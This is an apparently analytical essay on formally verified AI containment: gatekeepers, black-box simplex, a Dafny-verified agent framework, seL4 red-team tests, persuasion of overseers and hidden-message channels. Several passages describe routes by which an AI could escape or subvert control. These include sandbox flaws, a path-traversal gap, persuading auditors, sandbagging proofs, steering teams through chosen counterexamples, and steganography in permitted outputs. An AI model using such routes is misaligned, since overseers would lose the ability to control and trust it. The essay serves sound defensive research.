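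The rule covers only the next hour, but it keeps the reservoir safe for as long as the model is correct. Whatever the AI does with its permission, the level at the end of the hour is at most 90. The backup can lower the water from any such level, to at most 88 after one hour, 86 after two, and so on. The designers prove this about the backup once, and after that the gatekeeper only has to check a sum.

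Looking one hour ahead would not be enough if the backup were slower. If the drain took an hour to open, the level could rise by another 4 before it started to fall. Adding 6 at level 80 could then bring the reservoir to 90 by the end of the first hour, which is within the limit, and to 94 before the drain opened. The gatekeeper would have to use h + u + 8 ≤ 90 instead, which allows at most 2 units at level 80. A gatekeeper has to check that the system can still be kept safe after an action, as well as that the action itself is harmless.

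The reservoir also shows why approving a whole controller can be difficult. The AI can only add water, so even a controller that never adds any will eventually break the limit if heavy rain continues. Starting at 50, such a controller could get approval for at most ten hours, since 50 + 10 × 4 = 90. For a longer period, the proof would have to cover the AI and the drain together.

### Black-box simplex

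Engineers have long used arrangements like the reservoir's. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the Simplex architecture, which was then twenty years old. Simplex lets an unverified, high-performance controller run a physical system while a decision module monitors the system and switches to a backup controller if danger approaches. Engineers certify the decision module and the backup in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

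A backup controller is easy to prove safe for a reservoir but may not be for a group of aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that engineers have no direct way to build a trusted backup when the system's dynamics are nonlinear. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) Instead of a proven backup controller, their design relies on a stored fallback plan that the decision module has already checked. An unverified program may have written that plan.

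The system repeats five steps:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. A planning program drafts a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and is meant to end in a safe condition.
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
4. The decision module carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it.
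5. The physical system moves to its next state, which depends on the command and on disturbances such as wind or rain.

A plan is permanently safe if it keeps the system within its limits at every step, under any disturbance the model allows, even if the last command repeats for ever. For a car, such a plan might be to steer to the side of the road and stop. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the paper suggests flying them in non-intersecting circles until a person can intervene.

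In the reservoir, a permanently safe plan at level 80 is "add 6, then drain for ever". The decision module checks that the level can't exceed 90 in any hour, stores the plan, and adds the 6 units. The stored plan is now "drain for ever". Suppose heavy rain then brings the level to 90 and the AI asks to add 3. The planner might propose "add 3, then drain for ever", or might malfunction and propose adding 10 every hour until the dam bursts. The decision module rejects either plan and starts draining, following the stored plan.

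Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the system always has a permanently safe plan in storage. It must start with one. Suppose that it has one at some step. The decision module either keeps this plan or replaces it with another that has passed the check, so the stored plan is still permanently safe. Carrying out the plan's first command keeps the system within its limits, whatever the disturbance. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, because the whole plan was safe for all future time. The next step therefore also begins with a permanently safe plan, and so does every step after that.

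The proof assumes nothing about the main controller or the planner. It holds even if either one is a neural network that makes mistakes or is trying to cause an accident. It does require a correct decision module and an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider the need for an accurate model overly burdensome, because traditional control theory also relies on such models.

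This comes close to a verified gatekeeper, except that the decision module runs a simulation instead of reading a formal proof. If the disturbances are uncertain, it computes all the states the system could reach. The planner's sequence still serves much the same purpose as a proof certificate, because the decision module only has to check the proposed way back to safety rather than search for one. If the computation would take too long, a gatekeeper could ask the AI for a formal proof along with the plan.

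Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that safety alone is easy to achieve. A decision module that rejects every new plan is safe, but in the reservoir it would leave the drain open. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the main controller keeps full control. Each of the controller's commands must leave some permanently safe plan available, the planner must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every permanently safe plan. Real components will often fail to meet these conditions, and the main controller will then lose control more often than necessary.

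The paper tests the design on a group of robots and on simulated F-16 fighters. In the F-16 test, neural networks steer aircraft across a circle towards one another. When the networks had direct control, two aircraft collided. With the decision module in place, fifteen aircraft crossed safely while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like a roundabout that no one had programmed. This is good evidence that the method works with unreliable controllers in a setting that engineers understand well. It is weaker evidence about an AI that might look for ways to cause effects that the model leaves out, since the theorem assumes that the controllers influence the system only through their commands. Mehmood and colleagues suggest isolating the controllers on dedicated hardware, so that they can't, for example, crash an operating system they share with the decision module.

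### Whether gatekeepers descend from the AI box

Most of the verified gatekeeper's techniques come from other fields and have a well-documented history there, so it is hard to argue that they descend from the AI box.

Formal verification supplied the overall structure. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe a verifier that takes a model of a system, a model of its environment and a property the system should have. The verifier outputs yes or no, and a no typically comes with an example of the system violating the property. With a world model as the environment and a safety specification as the property, this is most of guaranteed safe AI. The influence is direct, since Seshia is also a core author of the 2024 paper, which draws on his earlier work at length. That paper traces the three-part structure further back, suggesting that the first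 system with separate parts for modelling, specification and verification was arguably the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961.

The idea that an untrusted supplier should provide the proof came from computer security, where it is known as proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro call it a fundamental component of their approach and credit George Necula's 1998 thesis, though Necula and Lee had already described the method in 1996. They also borrow the blockchain idea of a smart contract, a program that carries out a transaction only if its conditions hold. Their "provable contracts" extend this to physical devices. Secure hardware in a drone or a factory would check an action against a formal specification before the device could perform it.

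Control theory contributed ways of proving that a physical system stays within limits. Dalrymple's thesis lists several, including barrier certificates, functions that mark out a boundary the system can't cross. A footnote mentions a decision module that switches between two neural networks, a design very close to Simplex. Ammann has since used black-box simplex as an example of how a gatekeeper and its backup could work.

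The word "descendant" fits better if it refers to the gatekeeper's role. In a 2025 defense of guaranteed safe AI, Ammann called the aim a "high security containment solution" for a highly advanced AI, from which people could still get useful information. Most early advocates of boxing could have said the same. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, similarly describes an intermediary between human users and a potentially dangerous system.

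Dalrymple and colleagues knew about the older debate. In a paragraph on boxing methods in their survey of related work, they call it a core feature of guaranteed safe AI that the verifier must approve any output before it affects the world. When they mention containment, they cite *Thinking inside the box*, the Oxford paper on oracles, but they treat boxing there as a separate precaution. They cite Vinge and Yudkowsky only among the people who warned about advanced AI. These references show that they saw the resemblance, but not that anyone arrived at the gatekeeper by trying to repair the box.

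The best candidate for a direct link between early ideas about AI boxing and verified gatekeepers is Eric Drexler. In 1993, Vinge disputed Drexler's confidence that superhuman machines could be confined. In the 2024 paper, Dalrymple thanked Drexler for the Open Agency Model, which divides an AI system into parts that specify a problem, solve it and check the solution, but the acknowledgement doesn't mention confinement.

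## Proving the container safe instead of each output

A gatekeeper needs a new proof for every controller or action it approves. Another way to make boxing rigorous is to prove a property of the software around the AI just once, for anything the AI might do.

A language model only produces text. When an AI agent reads a file or makes a payment, an ordinary program has turned the model's text into a request and carried it out. Developers call these programs agentic frameworks. Examples include LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK. These frameworks form the containment layer, through which an agent's actions reach external systems. Because this layer is conventional code, people can prove properties of it that nobody can prove of a large neural network. Moon and Varshney propose proving that it enforces a safety policy whatever the AI asks for. They compare it to a nuclear reactor's control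 rods, which drop under gravity if active control fails.

### A fixed menu and an arbitrary AI

The layer gives the AI a typed list of actions, each with blanks to fill in. One entry might be "read a file", with a blank for the file's name, and another "use a tool", with a blank for the tool's name. If the list has no entry for sending email, the AI can't send any through the layer, however much it knows about mail servers.

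Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about the code. In their program, the AI is a procedure with no body. The program specifies only that the procedure returns some action from the menu, so the verifier accepts a proof only if it holds for every action the procedure could return. Specialists call this treatment "havoc".

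The maker of a vending machine could similarly prove that no sequence of button presses releases a drink without payment. The proof would hold no matter who presses the buttons, because even a genius can press only the buttons on the machine. Moon and Varshney likewise need no assumptions about the AI's training, intelligence or goals. Their proof covers every series of requests the menu allows, including the most damaging one a hostile AI could find.

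### The soundness theorem

After each request, the layer produces what Moon and Varshney call a boundary event, such as opening a file. If the layer refuses the request, the event is one with no effect. A safety policy is a statement that is true or false of each step:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here, s is the layer's recorded state before the request, a is the action the AI asks for, e is the event that follows, and s′ is the state afterwards. A simple policy might require that any file e opens is in a particular folder. The policy can also refer to the state, so it can depend on the past, for instance by allowing no more than twenty steps.

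Proving this directly would be awkward, because working software contains many details that have nothing to do with safety. Moon and Varshney therefore use two models. The abstract model, M, keeps little more than the policy needs, such as which files the agent has read. The concrete model, I, describes how the implementation operates. They then prove that I refines M, which requires three things:

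1. The two models start in matching states.
2. Whenever I responds to an action, M can respond to the same action with a matching event and end in a matching state.
3. If M's step satisfies the abstract policy Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies the concrete policy Π_I.

The theorem says that if M satisfies its policy under every possible sequence of actions, and I refines M, then for any AI at all

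Π_I(sₙ, aₙ, eₙ, sₙ₊₁) for n = 0, 1, 2, …

In the proof, M runs alongside I and receives the same actions. They start in matching states, and the second condition keeps the states matched after each step. M is safe under every sequence of actions, including the one the AI chooses, so the third condition makes each step of I safe too.

### Routes around the interface

The theorem covers only the events in the model. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity," which means that every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and corresponds to an event in the model. A proof about the vending machine's buttons remains valid even if a thief gets a free drink by tipping the machine over. For an AI agent, the equivalent of tipping the machine might be a direct call to the operating system or a bug in the Python software that runs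 the layer.

The theorem does not prove that effect exclusivity holds for a given system. Engineers have to establish that by other means, so they again face Lampson's difficulty of listing every channel. Their advantage over him is that an AI that can only choose from a short menu has far fewer ways to interfere with the machine than a program that runs its own instructions.

Many useful agents lose that advantage because they can run code. If the menu includes "run this shell command", a single permitted action could delete a disk or contact a stranger's server. Moon and Varshney accept that their guarantee is then only as good as whatever restrains the command. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a command's side effects as well as the request to run it. The system can detect a network connection that starts inside a Python script, which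 a check on the original request could miss. It can also enforce rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions, such as no network access after it reads a sensitive file, and people can prove in Lean, a proof assistant, that a policy guarantees this. However, someone still has to trust the software that observes the effects.

The containment layer usually runs on top of a sandbox, a program such as Docker or Firecracker that restricts what other programs on the same machine can do. Engineers audit sandboxes but generally do not prove them correct. Moon and Varshney illustrate the risk with Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain privileges it should not have had. Researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2026, after it had existed for nearly a decade. AI agents also escaped from unverified test environments in 2026.

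Moon and Varshney recommend using a sandbox and a verified containment layer together. The sandbox limits the damage if the agent bypasses the layer, and the layer can prevent the agent from running code that would attack the sandbox.

They also argue that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable, because it depends on whether the specification matches the software, which a cleverer AI doesn't change. This is correct for requests made through the interface. But a more capable AI is more likely to find any gap elsewhere and escape through it, so the assumption of effect exclusivity needs more scrutiny as the AI improves.

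The trusted base also includes the policy, the rules for matching the two models, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the AI's text into an action from the menu. The concrete model leaves out timing and hardware, so no proof connects the model to the running Python program at those levels. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction for proofs in Lean, which can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that a deployed system meets those assumptions.

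### The PocketFlow experiment

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph in which each node does one job and the result determines which node runs next. The interface they verified has four types of action. Under their policy, the agent may read files only inside a workspace folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

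AI models did most of the proof work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the models, the specification and the proofs. Dafny would reject an invalid proof, but it can't check whether the specification matches what people wanted. An AI that has read the code may write a specification that only describes what the code does, which the code would satisfy even if it were unsafe. The pipeline therefore hides the implementation while the AI derives the safety property, and gives it only a description of the interface and a trusted template for the property.

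Each specification must then pass three tests, which Moon and Varshney call gates. First, it must parse and type-check within thirty seconds. Second, the pipeline strips out nearly everything the proof relies on, and Dafny must reject what is left. If Dafny accepted it, the specification would require almost nothing. Third, an AI inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny must reject the altered file.

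Moon and Varshney tested the pipeline on two workflows, an agent that reads files and one that retrieves documents to help it answer questions. They ran it twice on each workflow, once with the implementation hidden from the AI and once with it visible. Every path through both workflows passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Verification took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Showing the AI the implementation raised token use by 25 to 56 per cent, because it had more to read.

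They also compiled the verified program to Python and sent it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions. It recorded only the permitted ones.

In one of the successful runs, however, the specification left an important effect unmonitored. The document-retrieving agent keeps a list of documents it has read and is supposed to read only approved ones. The template had a list of tool calls and a rule that every call on the list must be to an approved tool, but it had no field for documents.

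When the AI couldn't see the implementation, it treated reading a document as a kind of tool call, so the rule that every tool call must be to an approved tool restricted which documents the agent could read. When it could see the implementation, it distinguished documents from tools and recorded no tool calls. The rule was then always satisfied because the list of tool calls was always empty, and the specification placed no restriction on which documents the agent read.

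This specification passed all three gates, which test whether the central part of the proof depends on the right things but not whether each safety rule ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that the agent can reach a state where the relevant list is not empty. That check would catch this error, but not a slightly wrong rule that does apply to real events.

The rule about files could have such a fault. The final theorem requires the path of every file the agent reads to start with the name of the workspace folder. Suppose the workspace is called /work. If the check compares only the text, the path /work/../private/key passes. On most systems the two dots mean "go up one folder", so that file is outside the workspace. Some other part of the program would have to resolve the path before the check.

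The experiment is good evidence that current AI models can produce this kind of proof for a very small framework at modest cost. It is much weaker evidence about frameworks used for large projects, which may have dozens of action types and more complicated ways of choosing what to run next. Moon and Varshney name LangChain as a natural next target. The unmonitored documents also show a risk of letting AI write specifications. The model showed no sign of trying to deceive anyone, but the error still passed every automatic check. Hiding the implementation prevented the error in this case, but one mismatched workflow is far too few to show how often that would work.

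The experiment also did not include an attacker looking for ways around the interface. Such an attacker could not disprove the theorem, but might show that effect exclusivity did not hold.

### Verified systems that people tried to break

Several years earlier, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had tested a verified container against that kind of attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the agency's attempt to build vehicles whose software attackers could not exploit. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people. At the start, professional testers had six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of the quadcopter in mid-flight.

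In the second phase, the engineers rebuilt the software so that the quadcopter's mission computer ran on seL4, a formally verified microkernel. A microkernel is the small part of an operating system that has to run with full privileges. seL4 divided the computer into two partitions, one for the verified, security-critical code and one for Linux and an unverified camera application. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter similarly.

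The testers got administrator access to the Linux partition, so they could run any code inside it. After six weeks they had not broken out or disrupted either vehicle's operation. During one flight they attacked from inside the quadcopter and destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working.

This is the closest to a real test of a verified box. The attackers knew the whole design, started inside the container and could look for routes its builders had missed, which is what the PocketFlow experiment lacked. But the attackers were human and had six weeks, and the rules excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware was correct. The box was also easier to secure than one holding a useful AI, because nobody depended on the camera application and the engineers could let it fail. An AI is useful only if some of its output leaves the box and people or machines act on it.

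Fisher and colleagues report that the seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code and a correctness proof of about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took another eleven, besides nine years of work on tools. PocketFlow is about a hundredth of the size, and its policy is much simpler than a full specification of a kernel's behaviour, so the two efforts are hard to compare. If AI can do most of this work, verifying a larger container becomes much more practical. Fisher and colleagues also advise against trying to verify existing software, because programmers who know they will need a proof can write code that makes it easier. Moon and Varshney did verify an existing framework, but it was one of the smallest they could have chosen.

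The record since then suggests that the proof was worth the effort. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code through testing or use since the team completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the code that starts it up. Testers of CompCert, a verified compiler, found a similar pattern. In six years of processor time, they found errors in an unverified part and in the compiler's model of the hardware, but none in the parts the proof covered.

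Even so, the seL4 proof of confidentiality rules out leaks through storage inside the kernel but not through timing.

### Rules about actions and knowledge of the world

Verifying a container takes far less knowledge of the world than building a gatekeeper that predicts consequences. In the reservoir example, a containment layer could enforce the rule "add at most 6 units an hour". Its designers could prove that it does so without knowing the size of the reservoir or anything about rain. But if the level starts at 80 and the AI adds 6 units every hour, which the rule allows, the water passes the limit of 90 in the second hour, even in dry weather.

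The designers could connect a gauge so that the layer's state includes the water level, h. The layer could then pass on a request for u units only if h + u + 4 ≤ 90, and containment verification could prove that the layer never breaks this rule. Containment verification could not prove that the gauge is accurate or that rain adds at most 4 units an hour. Those claims belong to the world model, and without them the designers would have no reason to choose this inequality.

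The two methods complement each other because developers can use a world model to show that a rule is worth enforcing and containment verification to show that the software enforces it. A gatekeeper is software that sits between an AI and the world, so its builders could use containment verification on it.

A container can still be useful without a good world model. Moon and Varshney point out that many feared failures, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server or tampering with monitoring software, require the AI to take an identifiable action. A rule can often forbid that action without anyone having to predict its consequences. Payments are harder to control, because rules can limit the amount and the recipient but can't ensure that a permitted payment isn't for something dangerous. The method doesn't cover whether a permitted message will mislead its reader.

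Some systems still rely on people for such decisions. In *Agenra* (2026), a verified program written in Lean checks each of an agent's tool calls before the tool runs, and some calls need a reviewer's approval. The program ensures that the approval exists and that the agent uses it up, but it can't verify the reviewer's judgement.

Quinn Dougherty of Forall LLC, a small contractor that applies formal methods to AI security, has instead explored using proof-carrying code to contain AI. The notice for one of his talks, *AI Safety Thursdays—Formal Containment*, describes a prototype. In the protocol he outlines in *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an AI can affect the world only by supplying pieces of code, each with a proof that it meets a human-written specification. The protocol checks each output, as a gatekeeper does, but needs no model of the physical world because its specifications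 cover only code.

Dougherty knows he is reviving an idea many of his readers consider discredited. He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could probably still escape from a formally verified box through side channels, the unintended physical traces of a computation. He is betting that AI will become vastly better than people at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, and that a box would be useful in the meantime. The PocketFlow proofs are a little evidence that AI is getting good at this kind of work, but they don't show which will come first.

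He also limits his hopes mainly to pure functions, which take an input and return an answer without changing anything else. A program that sorts a list is a typical example. He thinks proofs about code with wider effects are very far off. Moon and Varshney do prove something about effects, but only that the layer permits some and blocks others.

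## Whether the AI can still persuade its way out

Yudkowsky's best-known objection to boxing was that the AI would talk its guard into releasing it. The objection needs three things to be true:

1. A person can release the AI or act on its behalf.
2. The AI's words reach that person.
3. The words can change what the person decides.

The imaginary advocate on Yudkowsky's page denied that words could change his decision, and the AI-box experiment tested people who shared his confidence. A verified gatekeeper doesn't rely on people resisting persuasion, because they no longer make the decision. If the designers are careful, it also keeps the AI's words from reaching them.

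### Arguing with a proof checker

Suppose the AI in the reservoir example wants to add 8 units of water at level 80. It could tell a human guard that the sky is clear and that the city will need the water by August, and both claims might be true. The gatekeeper would still refuse, because its sum exceeds the limit of 90 and doesn't include the AI's reasons. In a more complicated system, the checker would also read a certificate written by the AI, but the certificate could change the verdict only if it were a valid proof or triggered a bug in the checker. The AI could exploit such a bug as it could exploit a guard's gullibility, which is another reason to keep the checker short.

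When the gatekeeper approves a request, it passes only a number between 0 and 10 to a valve, and nobody has to read it. Designers could easily lose this advantage. The operators will want to know why the AI asked for 6 units, and if somebody adds a comment field to the request, the AI can write to them. The proof about the water level doesn't cover what it writes. Adding an option to send messages to a containment layer's menu would have the same effect.

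The hourly decision about the valve is therefore safe from persuasion, as long as only the number passes. But the AI might still persuade the people who wrote the rule about rain or those who can disconnect the gatekeeper.

### The people who still make decisions

The people who write and audit the world model have a lot of contact with AI. In his first thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple wants AI models to extract physical parameters from drawings and spreadsheets, clean up inconsistent data, and discuss their proposed changes with reviewers much as programmers discuss code. A reviewer may therefore see a proposed line of the world model, the AI's argument for it, and data that an AI has cleaned up.

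These reviewers can change anything the proof assumes. If they accept a patch that lowers the maximum that rain is assumed to add from 4 units an hour to 3, every later proof will rely on the lower figure. A reviewer could therefore do something equivalent to releasing the AI by approving one plausible number, without anyone agreeing to release it or even discussing it. In the AI-box experiment, the guard had to open the box knowingly.

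The auditor has some protection that the guard lacked. People review every patch, so an AI that persuaded one expert would still have to get past others. Those reviewers can check the number against rainfall records without reading the conversation that led to it.

The people who decide how much risk is acceptable have less to check against, because no record shows whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of harm is too high. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann wants AI to help such people articulate their goals and reflect on them, even where their knowledge is tacit. This could be very useful, but an assistant that helps people work out their goals is also well placed to influence those goals.

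In Dalrymple's plan, another group, the stakeholders, decides whether to deploy a finished system. They use the proven guarantees to ensure that the expected benefits exceed the risks. The AI can't fake a guarantee, but the guarantee only bounds the risk. Somebody still has to estimate the benefits, and an AI that helps with the estimate could make a dangerous system look worthwhile. The stakeholders could also lower the standard, for example by accepting a controller that meets a looser limit than they first asked for.

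ARIA's programme also aims to build decision-support tools, whose output people read. The persuasion argument applies almost in full to these tools. Suppose an AI recommends a schedule of school closures during an epidemic, with a proof that infections in the world model stay below a limit if officials follow it. The recommendation is meant to change what the officials decide, and they have the power to act on it. The proof doesn't cover what else they might do after reading the AI's explanation of why the schedule is necessary, and the word "proven" may make them less inclined to question that explanation. The risk is smaller if the AI outputs only a table of dates.

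Some people can switch the gatekeeper off, such as engineers who need access for repairs and managers who give them orders. They are in the position of the original human guard, because a proof is no protection once the gatekeeper has stopped running. The AI may have no way to write to them, but they will see the effects of the gatekeeper's refusals. In the reservoir, every refusal wastes an hour and some water, even when no rain falls. After a dry month, a manager might reasonably ask why they keep the gatekeeper, and an AI could deliberately encourage this by repeatedly asking for slightly too much. Tegmark and Omohundro's formal rules for changing a specification, such as a required vote, could also apply to switching the gatekeeper off. That would help against one impatient manager, but much less if most of the voters are impatient.

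### How persuasive current models are

How much protection these people need depends partly on how persuasive AI is. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

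Most of the human persuaders had strong reasons to try. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three returned for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the control group.

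| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, so its columns add up to a slightly higher total. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for talking with a canvasser whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

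The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

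It is hard to say how much of this applies to trained auditors. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might persuade the people who audit it, but their experiments did not test that. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel who had no duty to check anything and lost little by changing their minds. An auditor has time, records and colleagues, and expects some claims to be wrong. The AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points at the 75th percentile, against 7.0 at the 25th), but a well-informed survey participant is not an expert. A 13-point shift in average agreement also doesn't show how often a person would reverse a firm refusal.

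The result about volume is more worrying. A world model of a power grid could run to thousands of lines, and an AI can supply reasons for each one faster than anyone can check them. Auditors could limit how much and how fast the AI writes, but the slowed-down AI still shifted participants' opinions by roughly ten points. The experiments apply more directly to the people who decide how much risk is acceptable, since, like the participants, they are forming opinions about policy with little to check them against.

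Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A review board that revisited a decision months later might therefore judge it more independently. But a patch that auditors have accepted stays in the model until somebody reopens the decision, even if the auditors have since drifted back toward their original opinions.

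### Keeping the strongest models away from people

The workflow in Dalrymple's first thesis contains a possible defence against persuasion, since it allows strongly superhuman models only for proof search and control. The diagram uses only "roughly human-level" models to discuss risks with stakeholders, consult scientists, and read papers and data. The text also describes the assistants that help write the world model as human-level or nearly so. The models most capable of manipulating people would therefore write for the proof checker instead of talking to people.

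This is better than letting one powerful model do everything, but the diagram doesn't define "human-level" or show how anyone would enforce the limit. A model's abilities are uneven, so a developer who wants one about as good as an engineer at describing a power grid may get one that is much better than an engineer at winning arguments. The models in the persuasion experiments were commercial ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The limit would have to apply to persuasion specifically, and checking it would take experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues. The weaker models also start as copies of the same frontier model as the stronger ones, so they might share any bad aims it got from pretraining.

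Even with a good limit, people see some results of the stronger models' work. Counterexamples from failed proofs can go straight into further training without anyone reading them. But Dalrymple also expects people to review sample runs of the system and to develop new safety specifications when the existing ones fall short. To do this, they need to know what went wrong.

In the reservoir example, suppose the AI keeps submitting controllers that fail only when it rains as hard as possible for ten hours. Every counterexample is correct according to the model. After the thirtieth, the team decides that the model is too cautious and lowers the limit on rain from 4 units an hour to 3. At level 80 the gatekeeper now lets the AI add 7 units, because 80 + 7 + 3 = 90. An hour of the heaviest real rain then takes the level to 91. The AI influenced the team without writing to them, by choosing which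 controllers to submit.

An AI could also influence the team by failing to find proofs. If it succeeds only after the team adds a convenient assumption, the team can't easily tell whether the earlier theorem was false or too hard to prove, or whether the AI never seriously tried.

This kind of influence is probably much weaker than conversation, because the AI has to act through failures and counterexamples instead of arguments. The team could refuse to relax any assumption without evidence that the AI did not influence, such as rainfall records. It could also hide the counterexamples from the people who write the model, but that would make the audit worse, because counterexamples are one of the best ways to find real mistakes in a specification.

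Decision-support tools have no such separation. If the workflow produces an adviser instead of a controller, the potentially superhuman system talks to people itself.

Ammann's 2026 thesis also brings AI closer to the auditors. She hopes that a small human team can steer and audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents, using tools that expose hidden assumptions and direct people's attention to where it is most needed. In describing these tools, she mentions no limit on the strength of the AI behind them. Auditors could hardly cope with so much material unaided, but an assistant that chooses what they look at can mislead them by leaving something out, without making a false claim they could catch.

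### Systems too manipulative to talk to

In her 2025 defence of guaranteed safe AI, Ammann argued that gatekeepers suit the AIs that make the persuasion objection serious. She described a middle range of capability in which AIs may be unsafe to talk to, because they might model and exploit human psychology, but can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles. A gatekeeper would let people use such an AI without conversing with it.

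A commenter who had done part of a doctorate in program synthesis said the approach would not handle persuasion. They asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it.

Such a model has to allow every reaction a real person might have. A self-driving car can cope with unpredictable pedestrians by driving slowly, but a person who reads a message from a highly persuasive AI might do whatever the AI wants. Unless the designers can rule that out, they may not be able to prove any message safe.

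Ammann concedes much of this. She doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. She also thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in aggregate.

An AI might still persuade its way out in a case like demand on a power grid. If a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, and they act independently, total demand has a standard deviation of 1,000 kilowatts, or 0.1 per cent of the average total. But the households would no longer act independently if the AI could send them all the same persuasive message.

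Ammann could answer the reader's objection by limiting the claim to tasks that need no conversation, such as setting valves or balancing a grid. The AI would not be talking to people, so the gatekeeper would need no theory of how they respond to persuasion. The reader anticipated this kind of answer and asked what fraction of economically valuable work the claim would still cover.

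## Whether an approved output can carry a hidden message

An AI that only sets a valve could still encode a message in its settings. Hiding a message in something that looks innocent is called steganography. Similarly, a prisoner who controls only a lamp switch can send Morse code, and a guard who checks only that the lamp won't start a fire will let the message through.

A gatekeeper leaves room for hidden messages. The AI may be able to choose among outputs that would all pass, or withhold an output altogether. It may also be able to vary what comes with an output, such as the certificate's wording or the arrival time. The AI's computer also gives off heat and radio waves while it runs, whatever the AI submits.

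A proof of safety doesn't close any of these channels, because it concerns what an output does within the world model. The model of the reservoir contains water, rain and a limit of 90, but no reader watching the valve. Adding a reader would not be enough. A setting of 3 carries information only because the AI could have chosen 5, so a proof that rules out messages has to compare what the AI did with what it would have done if it had known or wanted something else. Proofs of confidentiality for operating systems make this kind of comparison, but a gatekeeper that checks one output at a time can't, because it has only the output the AI chose.

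### Counting the permitted outputs

Although the proof doesn't close the first channel, it is easy to say how large that channel is. At level 80 the gatekeeper lets the AI add up to 6 units. If the valve accepts only whole numbers, the AI has seven permitted settings, and with a code that a reader knows, it can send one of seven messages in an hour. In two hours it can send one of 49, and in n hours one of 7ⁿ. Since b bits distinguish 2ᵇ messages, the limit for k permitted outputs is

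log₂(k) bits per output

With seven settings, approved outputs can carry at most about 2.8 bits an hour, or 67 bits a day if all seven stay available. No code can exceed this limit, because a reader can't tell apart two messages that produce the same output.

These settings stay available only if someone draws off water about as fast as the AI and the rain add it. Otherwise the level rises and fewer settings are permitted. At 85 the AI can add only 0 or 1, which is one bit, and at 86 it can add only 0. But a valve that accepted hundredths of a unit would have 601 permitted settings at level 80 and could carry 9.2 bits an hour. The city gains almost nothing from such precision, so rounding to whole units shrinks the channel with little loss.

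Even if the valve is hidden from view, the AI can still send a message through the water level. If it uses only the settings 0 and 6, someone who sees only the level and knows how much the city draws can read one bit an hour without error. Rain adds at most 4, so after accounting for the city's draw, the level rises by at most 4 after a 0 and by at least 6 after a 6.

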